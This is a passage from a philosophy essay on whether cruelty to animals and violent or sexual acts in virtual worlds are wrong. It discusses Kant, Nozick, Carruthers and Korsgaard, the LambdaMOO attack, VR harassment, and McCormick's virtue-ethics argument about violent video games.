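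Svoboda instead derives the prohibition from Kant's duty of moral self-perfection, which requires us to cultivate virtues such as benevolence. Anyone who has adopted that aim cannot consistently do things that erode the virtues he has. Svoboda proposes that knowingly causing unnecessary harm to a living thing always erodes them. Harm counts as unnecessary if its purpose is trivial or could be achieved by reasonable, less harmful means. This rules out burning ants for fun and, Svoboda thinks, probably eating much of the meat that people eat.

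Svoboda's and Baranzke's accounts both come closer to the constitutive version of the corruption argument than the orthodox reading does. They differ in that Baranzke denies that Kant's prohibition on cruelty to animals has anything to do with self-improvement. Svoboda's account still depends on cruelty having an effect, but the effect is on the cruel person's virtues, and other people need not suffer from it.

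### Nozick's question

In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks us to imagine a man who feels like snapping his fingers to some music but knows that, by a strange causal connection, this will kill 10,000 contented, unowned cows. Most of us think he has a reason not to snap his fingers. Some people say the reason is that such acts would brutalise him and make him more likely to kill people for pleasure. Nozick calls this supposed effect "spillover".

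His objection starts from the spillover theorist's concession that killing the cows is not wrong in itself, and that only its effect on the killer counts against it. If the killer keeps clearly in mind that he may do as he likes to animals but not to persons, it is hard to see why doing something innocent to an animal should make him more likely to do something terrible to a person.

We don't expect such spillover elsewhere. Nozick argues that enjoying hitting a baseball squarely with a bat doesn't make him noticeably more dangerous to people's heads, because he understands that people differ from baseballs. "Do butchers commit more murders?" he asks, adding that they should be compared with other people who have knives around. The question could be a reply to Kant's remark about English juries. Nozick also notes that the spillover theory gives the last person on earth no reason to avoid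 cruelty to animals, since there is nobody left to be brutal to.

Nozick grants that whether cruelty to animals spills over into how people treat each other is an empirical question. But he finds it puzzling that it would, at least among people who can distinguish animals from humans and act accordingly. If hurting animals makes people worse and hitting baseballs doesn't, the natural explanation is that animals already count for something, as Nozick believes they do. Marquis similarly objects that killing can brutalise only if it is already wrong.

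A defender of Kant can reply that his argument is about what we feel, whereas the line between animals and persons is something we understand. A batter feels no pity for the ball, but a man who beats a dog has to ignore its screams. If he gets good at ignoring screams, knowing that dogs are not people may not bring his pity back when he needs it. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), a defence of Kant on a philosophy blog, similarly argues that we deal with dogs using the same skills and habits that we use with people, so we can't simply set our character aside with a dog.

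This answers the baseball example fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of the causal version as a whole, because habits of feeling can be quite specific. A nurse in a burns unit learns to keep working while patients scream, and may be as tender as ever with her own children. Some people could presumably learn to be hard towards animals alone. Svoboda describes such a man, the "principled anthropocentrist", who has trained himself to regard harm to animals as morally irrelevant, fully believes this, and tortures kittens for amusement. He is no more dangerous to people than anyone else, so on the orthodox reading he has no moral reason to stop. Svoboda thinks that defenders of this reading must accept that result, and that it is a serious drawback.

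On Svoboda's view, the man does have a reason not to torture kittens, because doing so erodes his benevolence whether or not anybody else suffers. But a version of Nozick's question applies here too. A man who cheerfully takes an axe to a rotten shed shows no lack of benevolence, since nothing he does to the shed is bad for it in a way that matters. If harm to kittens were also irrelevant, it would be equally unclear why indifference to them was a failure of benevolence. Svoboda says that benevolence requires sincere concern for the well-being of others, just as nobody becomes a good friend by attending to his own friendliness and ignoring the friend. That is convincing, but it assumes that a kitten's well-being is a proper object of concern. Kant could avoid the assumption by saying that pity for kittens is valuable because it is useful to people, but he would then be back with the first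 reading and would have no answer to the principled anthropocentrist.

### The astronaut and her cat

Peter Carruthers agrees with Kant that animals have no moral standing, but he doesn't rest his case on predictions about what a cruel person will do next. In *The Animals Issue*, he assumes that most animals have conscious experiences and feel pain and fear. He denies them moral standing because he is a contractualist, who holds that moral rules are those rational agents would agree on to govern their conduct. They would agree either because they would choose the rules without knowing who they were going to be, as John Rawls proposed, or because nobody who wanted agreement could reasonably reject them, as T. M. Scanlon proposed.

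A rational agent, in this demanding sense, can follow universal rules and weigh what would happen if everyone adopted them. Animals can't do this, so they are not parties to the agreement. The parties also wouldn't appoint someone to speak for animals unless they already believed that animals deserved protection. Carruthers doesn't allow the parties any prior moral beliefs, because morality is supposed to come out of the agreement. Infants and senile old people are not rational agents either, but people everywhere are deeply attached to their own relatives. They would fight a state that treated their children as property, so the parties would protect all human beings to keep the peace.

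Carruthers admits that his theory would be in serious trouble if it couldn't condemn a group of teenagers who douse a cat in kerosene and are about to set it alight. Their act might be wrong because it upsets anyone who sees it, as a couple having sex on a park bench in daylight might. But that wouldn't explain why it is wrong for teenagers to burn a cat in their own garage, and Carruthers also gives an example in which no one else could see the cruelty.

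Astrid, a very rich woman tired of life on Earth, leaves the solar system for good in a rocket, with no radio and a cat for company. One day, out of boredom, she uses the cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out or be upset, and she will never meet another human being, so she is close to being Nozick's last person on earth. Most of us still think her act is very wrong. Carruthers says it is wrong because it shows her to be cruel, which makes his account an instance of the revealing version. He also thinks such acts encourage the cruelty they show.

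Carruthers gives two cases involving people to show that we sometimes judge acts in this way. In the first, Astrid has also brought her grandfather or, in another version, a lifelong servant. He dies, and she cuts up his body, keeps the pieces in the refrigerator and feeds them to the cat one by one. He was an atheist who had told her that she could do what she liked with his corpse. She harms nobody and violates no right, but Carruthers thinks that she acts wrongly because she shows contempt for her companion and for humanity. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals*, he says that the same act would show nothing bad about her if she were adrift in a life-raft and cut up her grandfather's corpse for bait to save her own life.

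The second case is Lazy Jane, a doctor at a medical conference. She is sitting in the hotel bar when a man collapses with what looks like a heart attack. She feels no impulse to help and goes on sipping her martini. Dozens of other doctors can see him, and help arrives at once, as she had every reason to expect. The man had no special claim to her help. Carruthers says her inaction was plainly wrong because it shows that she is callous.

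Neither case is as clear as he suggests. Suppose another doctor, in the next cubicle, jumps up in alarm, sees that six colleagues have already reached the man, and sits down again so as not to crowd them. He does no more for the patient than Jane does. We think much better of him, but it isn't obvious that he acted rightly and she acted wrongly. We may just be judging Jane's character, as we do with a man who saves a child to get into the newspapers. As for the corpse, some Tibetan communities respectfully cut up their dead and leave them for vultures. If Astrid's treatment of the body is wrong, it is because of her contempt for the dead man, and some people would say that she therefore does wrong him.

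### What makes a cruel character bad

Carruthers argues that the parties to his agreement have reason to care about character because they know that human beings have limited time, memory and attention, and that people act from feeling and habit in an emergency. A rule requiring everyone to rescue drowning strangers is of little use if people have to reason their way to it while the stranger drowns. So besides rules, the parties would agree on a duty to develop certain dispositions, such as a readiness to help others at little sacrifice to oneself, because each of them may one day need a neighbour to help start a car on a frosty morning or a passer-by to throw a rope.

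Once there is a duty to have these dispositions, people can praise or blame an act for the disposition it shows, even when the act does no damage. Carruthers can therefore criticise Astrid, because she still has a duty to be kind in her rocket, though her kindness can no longer benefit anybody.

This is an ingenious way of making character matter without having to predict harm in each case, but it still depends on harm to people. Carruthers says that a cruel character is bad because it is likely to lead to cruelty to people, which would violate their rights. If cruelty had no tendency to hurt people, his contractors would have no reason to discourage it. They want kindness in general for the sake of those who may need it, so what Astrid does to her cat is wrong only indirectly, because of the wrongs that cruel people do to other people.

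The same is true of Kant's first argument, in which sympathy is valuable because it serves morality in our dealings with other people. Both accounts describe a vice exercised on a creature without standing, but they explain why it is a vice by pointing to creatures that have standing. We found the same pattern with murder, where wanting a man dead was malicious only because death would be bad for him. An agent-based account can say that cruelty is bad in itself, as Slote says of malice. Carruthers cannot say this, because he sets out to derive morality from what rational agents would agree on in their own interests.

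Carruthers's account therefore faces a version of Wood's objection. If people who were cruel to cats were reliably kinder to people, the parties would have no reason to condemn cruelty to cats, and might have some reason to encourage it. Carruthers accepts something close to this. He thinks that attitudes to animal suffering and human suffering are closely linked in Western countries, because people there treat pets as family and teach small children not to be cruel by telling them not to pull out the cat's whiskers. He doubts that the link is part of human nature, and thinks the two attitudes are probably separate where people don't keep pets and deal with animals only as farmers do. In his view, someone in such a place who slowly strangles a dog because he believes it makes the meat taste better is not being cruel, though a Westerner who did the same would be.

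The accounts give different verdicts once the cruel person is unlikely to harm people.

| Case | Kant, first reading: cruelty leads to harming people | Svoboda: cruelty breaches a duty to oneself | Carruthers: cruelty shows a character that is dangerous to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Western teenager burns a cat for fun | Objectionable | Wrong | Wrong |
| Astrid throws darts at her cat | No objection | Wrong | Wrong |
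| A man who will never harm a person tortures kittens | No objection | Wrong | Unclear |
| A man strangles a dog for better meat, where attitudes to animals and people are separate | No objection | Wrong | Not cruel |

The third verdict in the last column is unclear because Carruthers links attitudes across a culture, while the kitten-torturer is an exception within one. Carruthers could say that the man has a duty to be the kind of person his culture needs, or that he shows nothing worrying about himself. In the last row, the dog suffers just as much as it would in Paris or Chicago. Many readers will see that as a reason to reject the theory, since the animal's pain seems to be what made strangling it cruel.

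### For the sake of the cat

When we imagine Astrid's cat, we think first about the cat, not about the people a woman like Astrid might have hurt. Critics have therefore objected that every form of this argument gives the wrong reason not to be cruel to animals. Peter Singer, whom Svoboda quotes, accepts that kindness to people and kindness to animals may often go together, but calls it speciesist to make this the real reason for being kind to animals.

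Carruthers replies that a kind person does act for the animal's sake. When she hears a cat scream, she feels sympathy and wants its pain to stop. She isn't trying to become a better person. But he distinguishes what moves her, which is the cat's pain, from why it is good for people to have such feelings, which is that they benefit human beings. In his view, people who believe that the cat itself has moral standing have confused the two.

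We accept the distinction elsewhere. Parental love is good for society because it gets children fed, but a mother doesn't feed her baby for society's sake. Explaining her love by its benefits isn't sinister, and her reason still holds because the baby really does matter. Carruthers's explanation, by contrast, undermines the kind woman's reason. On his theory, she is right to feel that the cat's pain calls for help, but wrong if she concludes that the cat has any moral claim on her. If she came to believe the theory, she would have to regard her sympathy as a useful habit that includes a mistaken idea.

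Cholbi thinks Kant gets the order of explanation backwards. If mistreating an animal is a misuse of our moral powers, that is because it wrongs the animal. Whether it wrongs the animal can't depend on what it does to us.

### The factory farm

Boonin-Vail grants Carruthers his contractualism and his argument from character, and asks what else they condemn. Carruthers first presented the argument in a 1992 book, also called *The Animals Issue*, in which he hoped to support ordinary beliefs about animals without condemning factory farming. He argued that an act shows a cruel character only if the agent causes suffering for a trivial reason. Cheap meat may be a trivial benefit, he said, but factory farm workers are earning a living, which is not a trivial motive.

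Boonin-Vail answers that workers usually choose between one job and another, not between this job and starvation. Even if some have no choice, the contractors are deciding what kinds of job there should be. Most workers only want a wage and would be just as content to earn it in another industry. The only people who would miss the old jobs are those who want to earn a living specifically by hurting animals, and the contractors have reason to discourage exactly that motive.

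The customers are an even harder case for Carruthers. Someone who buys meat lasagne instead of vegetable lasagne does it for a small increase in pleasure. He may be too tender-hearted to watch the animals suffer, but Boonin-Vail compares him with a man who can't bring himself to murder his wife and calmly hires someone else to do it. Boonin-Vail argues that if doing something ourselves shows a bad character, so does paying someone else to do it, though he doesn't equate buying meat with murder.

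Carruthers replies in his lecture notes that attitudes to animals and to people are linked but separable, and that a person can lose the first without weakening the second. Factory farmers may have done this, in which case their work shows nothing bad about them. But the teenagers who burned the cat may have done it too. Carruthers needs the link to be strong enough for burning a cat to count as evidence of cruelty, but weak enough for keeping pigs in crates not to. He could say that burning a cat for fun is different because the suffering itself is the attraction. That distinguishes the teenagers from the farmer, but hardly from Boonin-Vail's few workers who like the job for its cruelty, and he would still have to explain the lasagne-buyer's indifference.

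Boonin-Vail's other criticism concerns moral standing. In his 1992 book, Carruthers argued that the contractors would protect infants and severely disabled adults because there is no sharp line between humans who barely count as rational and those who barely don't, and unscrupulous people would exploit a rule that excluded some of them. Carruthers sees no difference between having standing and it being convenient to treat someone as if they had it, because on a contractualist view, to have standing is to be covered by principles that the contractors have reason to adopt. But he also says that the contractors have reason to want people who care about animals for the animals' own sake. Boonin-Vail concludes that, by the same reasoning, animals have standing as well, and that if their standing is only a useful illusion, so is that of infants.

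Carruthers gives a partial answer in his later essay. He argues that attachment to children and aged parents is universal, while attachment to pets may be a local custom, so contractors everywhere would protect infants but only some would have reason to foster sympathy for cats. This limits how widely cats are protected, but it doesn't obviously show that they have no standing where people do keep them and learn kindness from them.

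### Kantians who give animals a claim

Other philosophers have tried to keep Kant's ethics but drop his conclusion about animals. The best known is Christine Korsgaard, who, as *Korsgaard on animals and ethics* reports, rejects his explanation of what is wrong with shooting the old dog. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) starts from the way we value our own good. A woman with toothache assumes that relieving the pain is worthwhile and that other people have reason not to make it worse. She assumes this because the pain is bad for her as a creature with feelings, not because she is a rational being who can make moral laws. If she values her own good for that reason, consistency requires her to value the good of other such creatures too.

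Korsgaard agrees with Kant that only rational beings can make moral laws, but she thinks those laws can protect other beings too. Parliament makes laws that protect children, who cannot vote, and a child has a complaint against anyone who breaks them. Similarly, only human beings make the moral law, but they have reason to make one that protects dogs, so a man who torments a dog violates a duty to the dog.

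Timmermann doubts an earlier version of her case, which relied partly on the idea that every living thing strives to preserve itself and is in that sense a law to itself. He objects that the laws governing an animal's behaviour are laws of nature, and that a rubber ball that springs back into shape when kicked also preserves itself. This is a good objection to resting the case on self-preservation, but it doesn't affect the argument from toothache, because a ball can't feel pain. Kant would probably have resisted that argument for another reason. He thought that rational beings would gladly be free of their animal nature if they could, so he would not have accepted that our animal good gives us a claim on others unless it served our reason.

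Korsgaard has since argued, in *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*, that humanity as a whole controls the fate of other creatures, and that animals hold rights against humanity collectively to be treated in ways consistent with their good. She thinks the law should enforce these rights. She proposes a third legal category for animals, between persons and property, because persons in her sense can judge their own conduct by standards of right and wrong. She also holds that individuals have duties to treat animals well, and in particular to avoid cruelty.

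Other Kantians argue for duties to animals in different ways. Cholbi treats animal welfare as good independently of rational nature, and derives a duty to promote it that leaves people some choice about how. Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, extends to animals Kant's duty to promote the happiness of others. *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* instead rejects the premise that animals are not rational.

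If any of these arguments succeeds, the dog is a victim, and its owner's cruelty is wrong for the ordinary reason that it harms the dog. Cruelty may still harden the heart, and Timmermann, who argues that animal pain has direct moral weight, keeps Kant's argument in this secondary role. He also suggests that the argument may explain what is ungrateful, as distinct from cruel, about killing an old dog after ten years of faithful service. This explanation would matter most if the killing were painless.

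The corruption argument has to explain more of the wrong when the thing destroyed cannot suffer. According to Timmermann, Korsgaard finds Kant's reasoning plausible for plants. Kant's examples of lifeless things are crystals and other products of nature. Timmermann notes that Kant never mentions artefacts, things people have made, as something we could have a duty not to destroy, and wonders whether Kant thought that destroying them did the destroyer no psychological harm.

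## Virtual acts that harm a real person

A figure on a screen can't suffer, but a person controlling it can. When there is such a person, a critic of virtual cruelty may not need the corruption argument, because the act has an ordinary victim.

### The attack in LambdaMOO

In 1993 LambdaMOO was a text-only virtual world with more than a thousand users, running on a Xerox research computer in California. Users typed commands to make their characters talk and move around an imaginary mansion, and everyone whose character was in a room read the same descriptions of what happened there.

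Julian Dibbell's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (*The Village Voice*, 1993) describes how a young man at New York University logged in one Monday night in March as a clown called Mr. Bungle. He used a program known as a voodoo doll, which attributed actions to other people's characters, to make two of them, legba and Starsinger, appear to perform degrading and violent sexual acts in front of a crowd in the living room of an online mansion. Someone threw his character out, but the program also worked from a distance, and he continued until an experienced user shut the clown in a virtual cage.

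The attack involved no physical contact. The woman who played legba was a doctoral student in Seattle, and the woman who played Starsinger was in Pennsylvania. Yet the student later told Dibbell that tears had been streaming down her face as she wrote her first public statement about the attack, and that the force of her reaction had baffled her. Two days after the attack, she asked for the clown's account to be deleted, writing, "He hurt us both."

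When other users asked Mr. Bungle why he had done it, he called it "purely a sequence of events with no consequence on my RL [real-life] existence". That may have been true of his own life, but on a victim-based account the wrong depends on how he affected the lives of the two women who played legba and Starsinger. If software had been running those characters, the same words would have appeared on the same screens, and he could have upset only the onlookers.

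It is harder to say what he did to the women, because he didn't injure them or take anything they owned. Philosophers have offered several explanations of how someone can wrong another person through a game character, and these don't all cover the same acts.

### Distress caused on purpose

In *Virtual killing*, Mildenberger (2016) imagines Gillian in Oxford and Sean in Cambridge, both logged in to the same virtual world. Gillian's character shoots Sean's dead without provocation, and Sean swears and thumps his desk. Mildenberger argues that such a killing is wrong if Gillian deliberately evokes unpleasant emotions in Sean without his consent.

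Some philosophers doubt that people can really be angry about events they know are fictional. On one theory, Sean is playing along with the story and only pretends to be angry. On another, the thought of the killing is enough to make him truly angry. Mildenberger adds that Sean may be angry with Gillian herself, for using the game to annoy him. The choice of theory doesn't matter much here, because all three kinds of anger can be unpleasant. Mildenberger also describes a father who joins in his daughter's dolls' tea party, announces that his doll is an alien wearing her friend's skin, and tears the head off the other doll. The girl runs away screaming. Her father wronged her, because his make-believe really frightened her.

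This doesn't make every virtual killing wrong. Players who enter a contest in which killing is allowed can be expected to know the rules, and the frustration of losing is a normal part of competing. But many virtual worlds have no contest to win. Players known as griefers kill the same person's character over and over for fun, and Mildenberger cites a 2006 report that about a quarter of customer support calls to the makers of virtual worlds concerned griefing. The terms of use typically forbid it, so a griefer can't defend himself by saying that his victim agreed to the rules.

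Mildenberger's account is less convincing when it goes beyond griefing. In another of his examples, Gillian and Sean have been playing inseparable friends who fight evil together. Without warning, Gillian's character shoots Sean's and reveals that she has served the dark side all along. Mildenberger thinks this can wrong Sean, because he never agreed to this turn in a story the two were telling together. Many players would call it a good twist and say that anyone who joins an unscripted story accepts that other people may upset his plans. Whether Sean has a complaint seems to depend on what the two understood they were doing, not on how angry he gets.

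Distress also can't be all that was wrong in LambdaMOO. Users there could type "@gag" to keep another user's text off their own screens, and some people thought this was all the protection anyone needed. Dibbell objected that everyone else in the living room would still have read the descriptions. He compared the gagged user to a woman who has passed out drunk and is fondled by strangers. Like the hermit who was gassed in his sleep, she is a victim even though she feels nothing at the time.

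### Attachment to an avatar

People who are upset about what happens to their avatars, the figures that represent them in a virtual world, often hear that they are too involved with a character. Wolfendale (2007), in *My avatar, my self*, argues that anyone who dismisses attachment to an avatar as morally unimportant would also have to dismiss attachment to possessions, people and communities, which we take seriously. She thinks an avatar expresses its user's identity and view of herself, so attachment to it deserves the moral weight we give to other attachments that do the same. On this view, a user's attachment to her avatar doesn't excuse someone who harms her through it, just as a widow's fondness for her wedding ring doesn't excuse a burglar who steals it.

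The way players talk supports her. Mildenberger reports the philosopher David Velleman's observation that skilled players use an avatar as a tennis player uses a racket, without thinking about the controls, and say "I went there", not "my avatar went there". Danaher, in *The Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault*, cites a study of 279 users of Second Life, a virtual world with three-dimensional avatars. It found that how strongly users felt present in their virtual selves affected their health, appearance and well-being offline. This suggests that avatars matter to their users, though it doesn't show that every attack on an avatar wrongs someone.

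Wolfendale shows that the loss can be real, but a real loss isn't always a wrong. A player who has spent years building up a character may grieve when a rival destroys it in a fair fight, and he loses as much as he would have lost to a cheat. Football supporters can be heartbroken by a defeat, but the winning side owes them no apology. We can judge how much a player has lost from his attachment to the character, but to know whether anyone wronged him we also need to know what the other player was entitled to do.

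### Using another player

On Kant's theory, a man who beats a dog does not wrong the dog, but a player who mistreats an avatar can wrong the person behind it. Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. According to one Kantian argument about online games, a player does this when he uses another player in a way she has had no opportunity to consent to.

Consent can be tacit. A woman who walks out of her front door allows strangers to look at her, whether or not she would agree if they asked. Similarly, someone who joins a war game allows other players to shoot at her character. An ordinary defeat therefore doesn't wrong her, no matter how much it hurts or how fond she was of the character.

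A player hasn't tacitly consented to an act if she couldn't have known she was agreeing to it. In the shooting game *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds*, groups have invited a stranger onto their team, used his help and then killed his character. In 2006 some players of *World of Warcraft*, an online fantasy game, held an in-game funeral for a member of their group who had died in real life, and a rival group killed the mourners' characters. The game permits killing, but it is far from clear that the mourners had agreed to it at a funeral.

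The argument also implies that it is wrong for experienced players to hunt newcomers who have not yet learned the rules. That case is weaker, because a newcomer to a war game presumably knows that somebody may shoot her. Similarly, a chess beginner who loses in four moves did not foresee the loss, but she did agree to be beaten by legal moves. If it is wrong to hunt the newcomer, the more likely reason is Mildenberger's, that the hunter enjoys making her miserable.

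In LambdaMOO the lack of consent is much clearer. Users expected others to speak to their characters and even play jokes on them, and legba's user wrote that voodoo dolls were mostly amusing, but this wasn't consent to being the subject of a stranger's sadistic fantasies. The clown used the two women's characters, and through them the women, to put on a show. He would have used them this way even if both had gagged him and read none of it. Frick's account of wronging supports the same conclusion, since either woman could reasonably have refused.

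So consent does most to settle whether a virtual act wrongs another player. Distress and attachment help to explain how badly.

### "Just log off"

Some people argue that a victim of virtual abuse consents by staying, because she can usually stop it by switching off the computer. Danaher calls this a virtual version of the claim that a victim of sexual assault was "asking for it". The argument makes her responsible for escaping, when the other person should have found out whether she was willing. Some victims freeze, and requiring victims to leave would in practice drive many women out of virtual worlds.

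The reply is more reasonable about a single insult from a stranger, because a player who can leave at once loses little. But even then, her staying doesn't show that she agreed to be insulted. Someone who walks home through a park knowing there are muggers about takes a risk but doesn't give anyone permission to rob him. The risk in virtual worlds is considerable. In a 2018 survey of more than 600 users of virtual reality, which Danaher cites, 49 per cent of the women and 36 per cent of the men had experienced sexual harassment at least once.

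### Assaults in headset worlds

A virtual reality headset fills the wearer's view with a scene that moves as she turns her head. In 2016 the journalist Jordan Belamire (a pseudonym) wrote about playing the virtual reality archery game *QuiVR*. Another player began groping the air where her body would have been, and when she screamed at him to stop, he chased her and did it again.

Players of *QuiVR* appeared to one another as a floating helmet and a pair of hands. Such an avatar expresses very little about its owner, so Wolfendale's account doesn't explain this case as well as it explains legba's. The man invaded something closer to Belamire's sense of her own body. Michelle Cortese, a virtual reality researcher and past victim of sexual violence, described a similar reaction to harassment in a headset. She froze and braced for an attack that could not physically reach her.

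Like Cortese, volunteers in pit studies know where they are. They stand on a platform little more than an inch high while a headset shows them the edge of a deep pit. They know they can't fall, but their bodies show signs of stress. Danaher takes this as evidence that events in virtual reality can do real harm. The studies are good evidence that knowing an event is virtual doesn't prevent fear, but a brief fright in a laboratory is much less severe than the trauma some victims report.

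Whether a virtual act can legally be sexual assault depends largely on whether sexual assault requires touching. The Sexual Offences Act 2003, which applies in England and Wales, defines it as intentional sexual touching. Danaher (2018), in *The Law and Ethics of Virtual Sexual Assault*, points out that on this physical view most virtual assaults only simulate sexual assault, though they might be punishable as another offence. The exception would be an assault through haptic equipment, which transmits the sensation of touch over a network. If sexual assault is instead an interference with a person's sexual agency, a virtual act can be a real sexual assault. Danaher takes a middle position, that some sexual acts are essentially physical and others largely social.

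Courts have sometimes punished sexual offences committed at a distance. In the English case *R v Devonald* (2008), a man posed online as a young woman and tricked a teenage boy into a sexual act in front of a webcam, to humiliate him. He was convicted of causing a person to engage in sexual activity without consent, an offence that doesn't require the offender to touch anybody. A Swedish court convicted a man of rape for getting children to perform sexual acts over a webcam. Both cases, however, involved the victims' own bodies, unlike the attack on the LambdaMOO women. Belgian police investigated an alleged rape in Second Life in 2007, but nobody was charged.

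Danaher notes that the law usually grades physical assaults by how much harm they do, but rarely requires harm to the victim for rape or sexual assault. These offences are defined mainly by the absence of consent. A virtual sexual assault could therefore be the same general kind of wrong even if the victim recovered within an hour. It need not be equally grave, because it ordinarily carries no risk of pregnancy, disease or bodily injury. On a victim-based account, these differences can make it less serious even when the attacker's motives are just as vicious.

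The users of LambdaMOO seem to have seen it this way. They freely called the attack rape, but they wanted the man removed from LambdaMOO and showed little interest in reporting him to his university or having him prosecuted under California's law on obscene phone calls. About fifty supported deleting his account, and a dozen or so objected, partly because no rule forbade what he had done. A long meeting settled nothing, and one of the system's administrators then deleted the account on his own initiative. LambdaMOO's chief designer, Pavel Curtis, later set up binding votes, and users were eventually able to bring complaints before judges chosen by both sides. Mr. Bungle seems to have come back under another name within days of the deletion.

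Companies now make most of these decisions. The makers of Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, permanently banned a user in 2018 over a simulated assault on a seven-year-old girl's character. *Homogenising harm across realities* (Ananny, 2026) compares the rules of Roblox and three other virtual worlds, Horizon Worlds, VRChat and Zepeto, with those that Meta applies to its social media. The rules define harm in very similar ways, despite some new provisions for immersive worlds. Rules designed for text, images and video fit poorly with harms that people experience through a virtual body, such as groping.

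There is also no agreement on who should have the authority to act. Balarabe (2026), in *Digital sovereignty and jurisdictional complexities in the metaverse*, argues that states can't govern immersive worlds from the top down because platforms, protocol designers and users already share the power. He proposes dividing legal functions among them, with arrangements for one to step in when another fails. Internet Policy Review's *The governance gap*, an opinion piece from September 2026, argues that policymakers are ignoring decades of evidence about how virtual communities govern themselves. LambdaMOO's experience partly supports this. Its users could make rules, but they couldn't keep a banned man from opening another account.

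### Nobody behind the figure

A computer-controlled character can also attack a person's avatar and badly frighten the person. Danaher assumes that such a character isn't morally responsible for what it does. Unless its designers are to blame, the person has been harmed but not wronged, like someone killed by a falling boulder.

In the reverse case, a player attacks a character run by software, as in case D. If he plays alone, he distresses nobody, the character expresses no real person's identity, and there is nobody whose consent he needs. Danaher thinks the act still deserves attention because it may reveal something about the player's moral character. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* defends a different objection, that simulating wrongdoing is disrespectful and to that extent wrong, whatever its effects. If the player does wrong, the reason must lie in him or in what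 his act means to the society around him.

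## The corruption argument against simulated violence

In 2001 the philosopher Matt McCormick asked whether the common feeling that violent video games are wrong could be justified. He tried utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Aristotle's, and concluded that only Aristotle's gives us a good reason to object to a game that hurts nobody.

### Why McCormick turned to Aristotle

Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's well-being. The stabbing in case D has no victim, so a utilitarian critic must argue that playing makes later harm more likely, just as getting drunk at home makes a man more likely to go out and start a fight. McCormick calls such acts risk-increasing. The critic must show that violent games increase the risk, and then that the extra harm outweighs the pleasure they give to many people. We let people ski and play rugby even though some of them break their necks. In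 any case, one evening's play could have only a trivial effect.

Ryland, in *Getting away with murder*, summarises why McCormick rejects the Kantian objection. A virtual murder violates at most an indirect duty, like the duty Kant thought we had concerning dogs. Players of violent games can also treat one another badly by being bad sports, but so can tennis players, and a critic who condemned the games for this would have to condemn competitive sport too.

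*Getting 'virtual' wrongs right* notes that McCormick then appeals to the Holodeck, a room in the television series *Star Trek* where the crew can meet lifelike simulated people. Suppose a man goes there every evening to commit simulated murders. Most of us would be uneasy about him, though he has hurt nobody else. McCormick explains our unease by arguing that the man is hurting himself, because simulating immoral acts erodes his character and makes it harder for him to live what Aristotle called a eudaimon life, one that goes well as a whole.

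The explanation depends on Aristotle's account of habit. "Men acquire a particular quality by constantly acting in a particular way," he wrote. A girl whose parents make her share her sweets may do it grudgingly at first, but if all goes well, she comes to like sharing and does it without being asked. Fröding and Peterson (2013), in *Why computer games can be essential for human flourishing*, stress that virtue has an emotional side as well as an intellectual one, and that a virtuous person sees the point of what she does and acts for that reason. Repetition alone is therefore not enough. A man whose employer takes a donation from his wages every month does not grow more generous if he has forgotten about it. McCormick applies the same account to vice, and his argument about case D runs as follows.

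1. A player who stabs bystanders for pleasure, evening after evening, repeats a cruel act with the feelings that go with it.
2. People who repeat cruel acts with those feelings become crueller.
3. A crueller person treats real people worse and has a worse life himself.
4. So the player has a reason to stop.

This is the causal version of the corruption argument. Its third premise makes two claims, and McCormick relies mainly on the one about the player's own life. Other philosophers are more concerned with the effects on other people. Nahmias (2012), answering a question from the public, could think of only two ways virtual acts could be open to moral judgement. They may affect real people, or they may shape the player's character so that he is more likely to behave unethically in the real world.

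The first premise is harder to defend than it looks, because it assumes that stabbing a bystander in a game is cruel. If it isn't, Aristotle's account gives no reason to expect that a player who does it a thousand times will develop a vice. Marquis made the same objection to the claim that killing brutalises the killer. McCormick's argument therefore requires that simulated cruelty count as practice for real cruelty, even though it isn't real itself.

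### Whether pretending is practice

Simulation can sometimes prepare people very well for real situations. Electronic Book Review's *Representation, Enaction, and the Ethics of Simulation* points out that airlines and armies use simulators to train people, and that psychotherapists use them to treat phobias. Patients who have got used to virtual lifts and bridges go on to use real ones. Yet the games industry denies that its products have any effect on real life. *Playing for fun, training for war* (Sparrow, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point about armies that train soldiers on video games. Either this training doesn't work, or some games do shape the people who play them.

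The phobic patient is a better comparison for the player than the trainee pilot is. The trainee uses a simulator to learn a skill she intends to use. Players who stab a bystander in a game learn little about using a knife, and hardly any intend to stab anyone. In the patient's case, the simulation changes a feeling. If fear of heights can wear off in a simulation, perhaps horror at blood can too.

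But this would be numbing, which differs from the habituation Aristotle described. It could happen to a player who never had a cruel thought, as it did to the medical student who got used to operations. It is also far from certain that numbness to pictures of blood would extend to real blood in a player who, unlike the patient, isn't trying to transfer it to real life. Only evidence can settle whether it would, as Nozick said of spillover from animals to people.

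McCormick's first premise seems obvious to anyone who thinks killing someone in a game is like killing someone in life, but with reduced consequences. Davnall describes this as the standard approach, but doubts that virtual acts get all their moral features from the acts they resemble, because it also matters who is playing. If a white supremacist plays a game about killing people of colour, that is far more clearly wrong than if a person of colour plays one about killing Nazis. Davnall's example changes the targets as well as the player, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who is playing. But if the white supremacist and a bored teenager with no views on race played the same game, their acts would resemble the same real killings to the same degree, and most people would still judge them differently.

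Gooskens (2010), in *The ethical status of virtual actions*, goes much further and denies that the words "right" and "wrong" apply to purely virtual acts. He draws on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which studies how things appear in experience. When I look at a photograph of my grandfather, I see a piece of card, but it is as if I were seeing him. Gooskens thinks that intentions in a game have the same "as-if" quality. A player who stabs a character doesn't intend to stab anyone, but acts as if he were a character who did. Gooskens concludes that a purely virtual act can't be morally judged, because it has neither real consequences nor a real intention behind it.

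On this view, the player never repeats a cruel act and so could never begin to form the habit McCormick fears. Danaher, writing on Philosophical Disquisitions, objects that Husserl's idea is implausible for feelings, since someone who watches a documentary about suffering children feels real pity. Danaher also points out that Gooskens considers only consequences and intentions, leaving out virtue ethics, the theory most likely to support criticism of the player.

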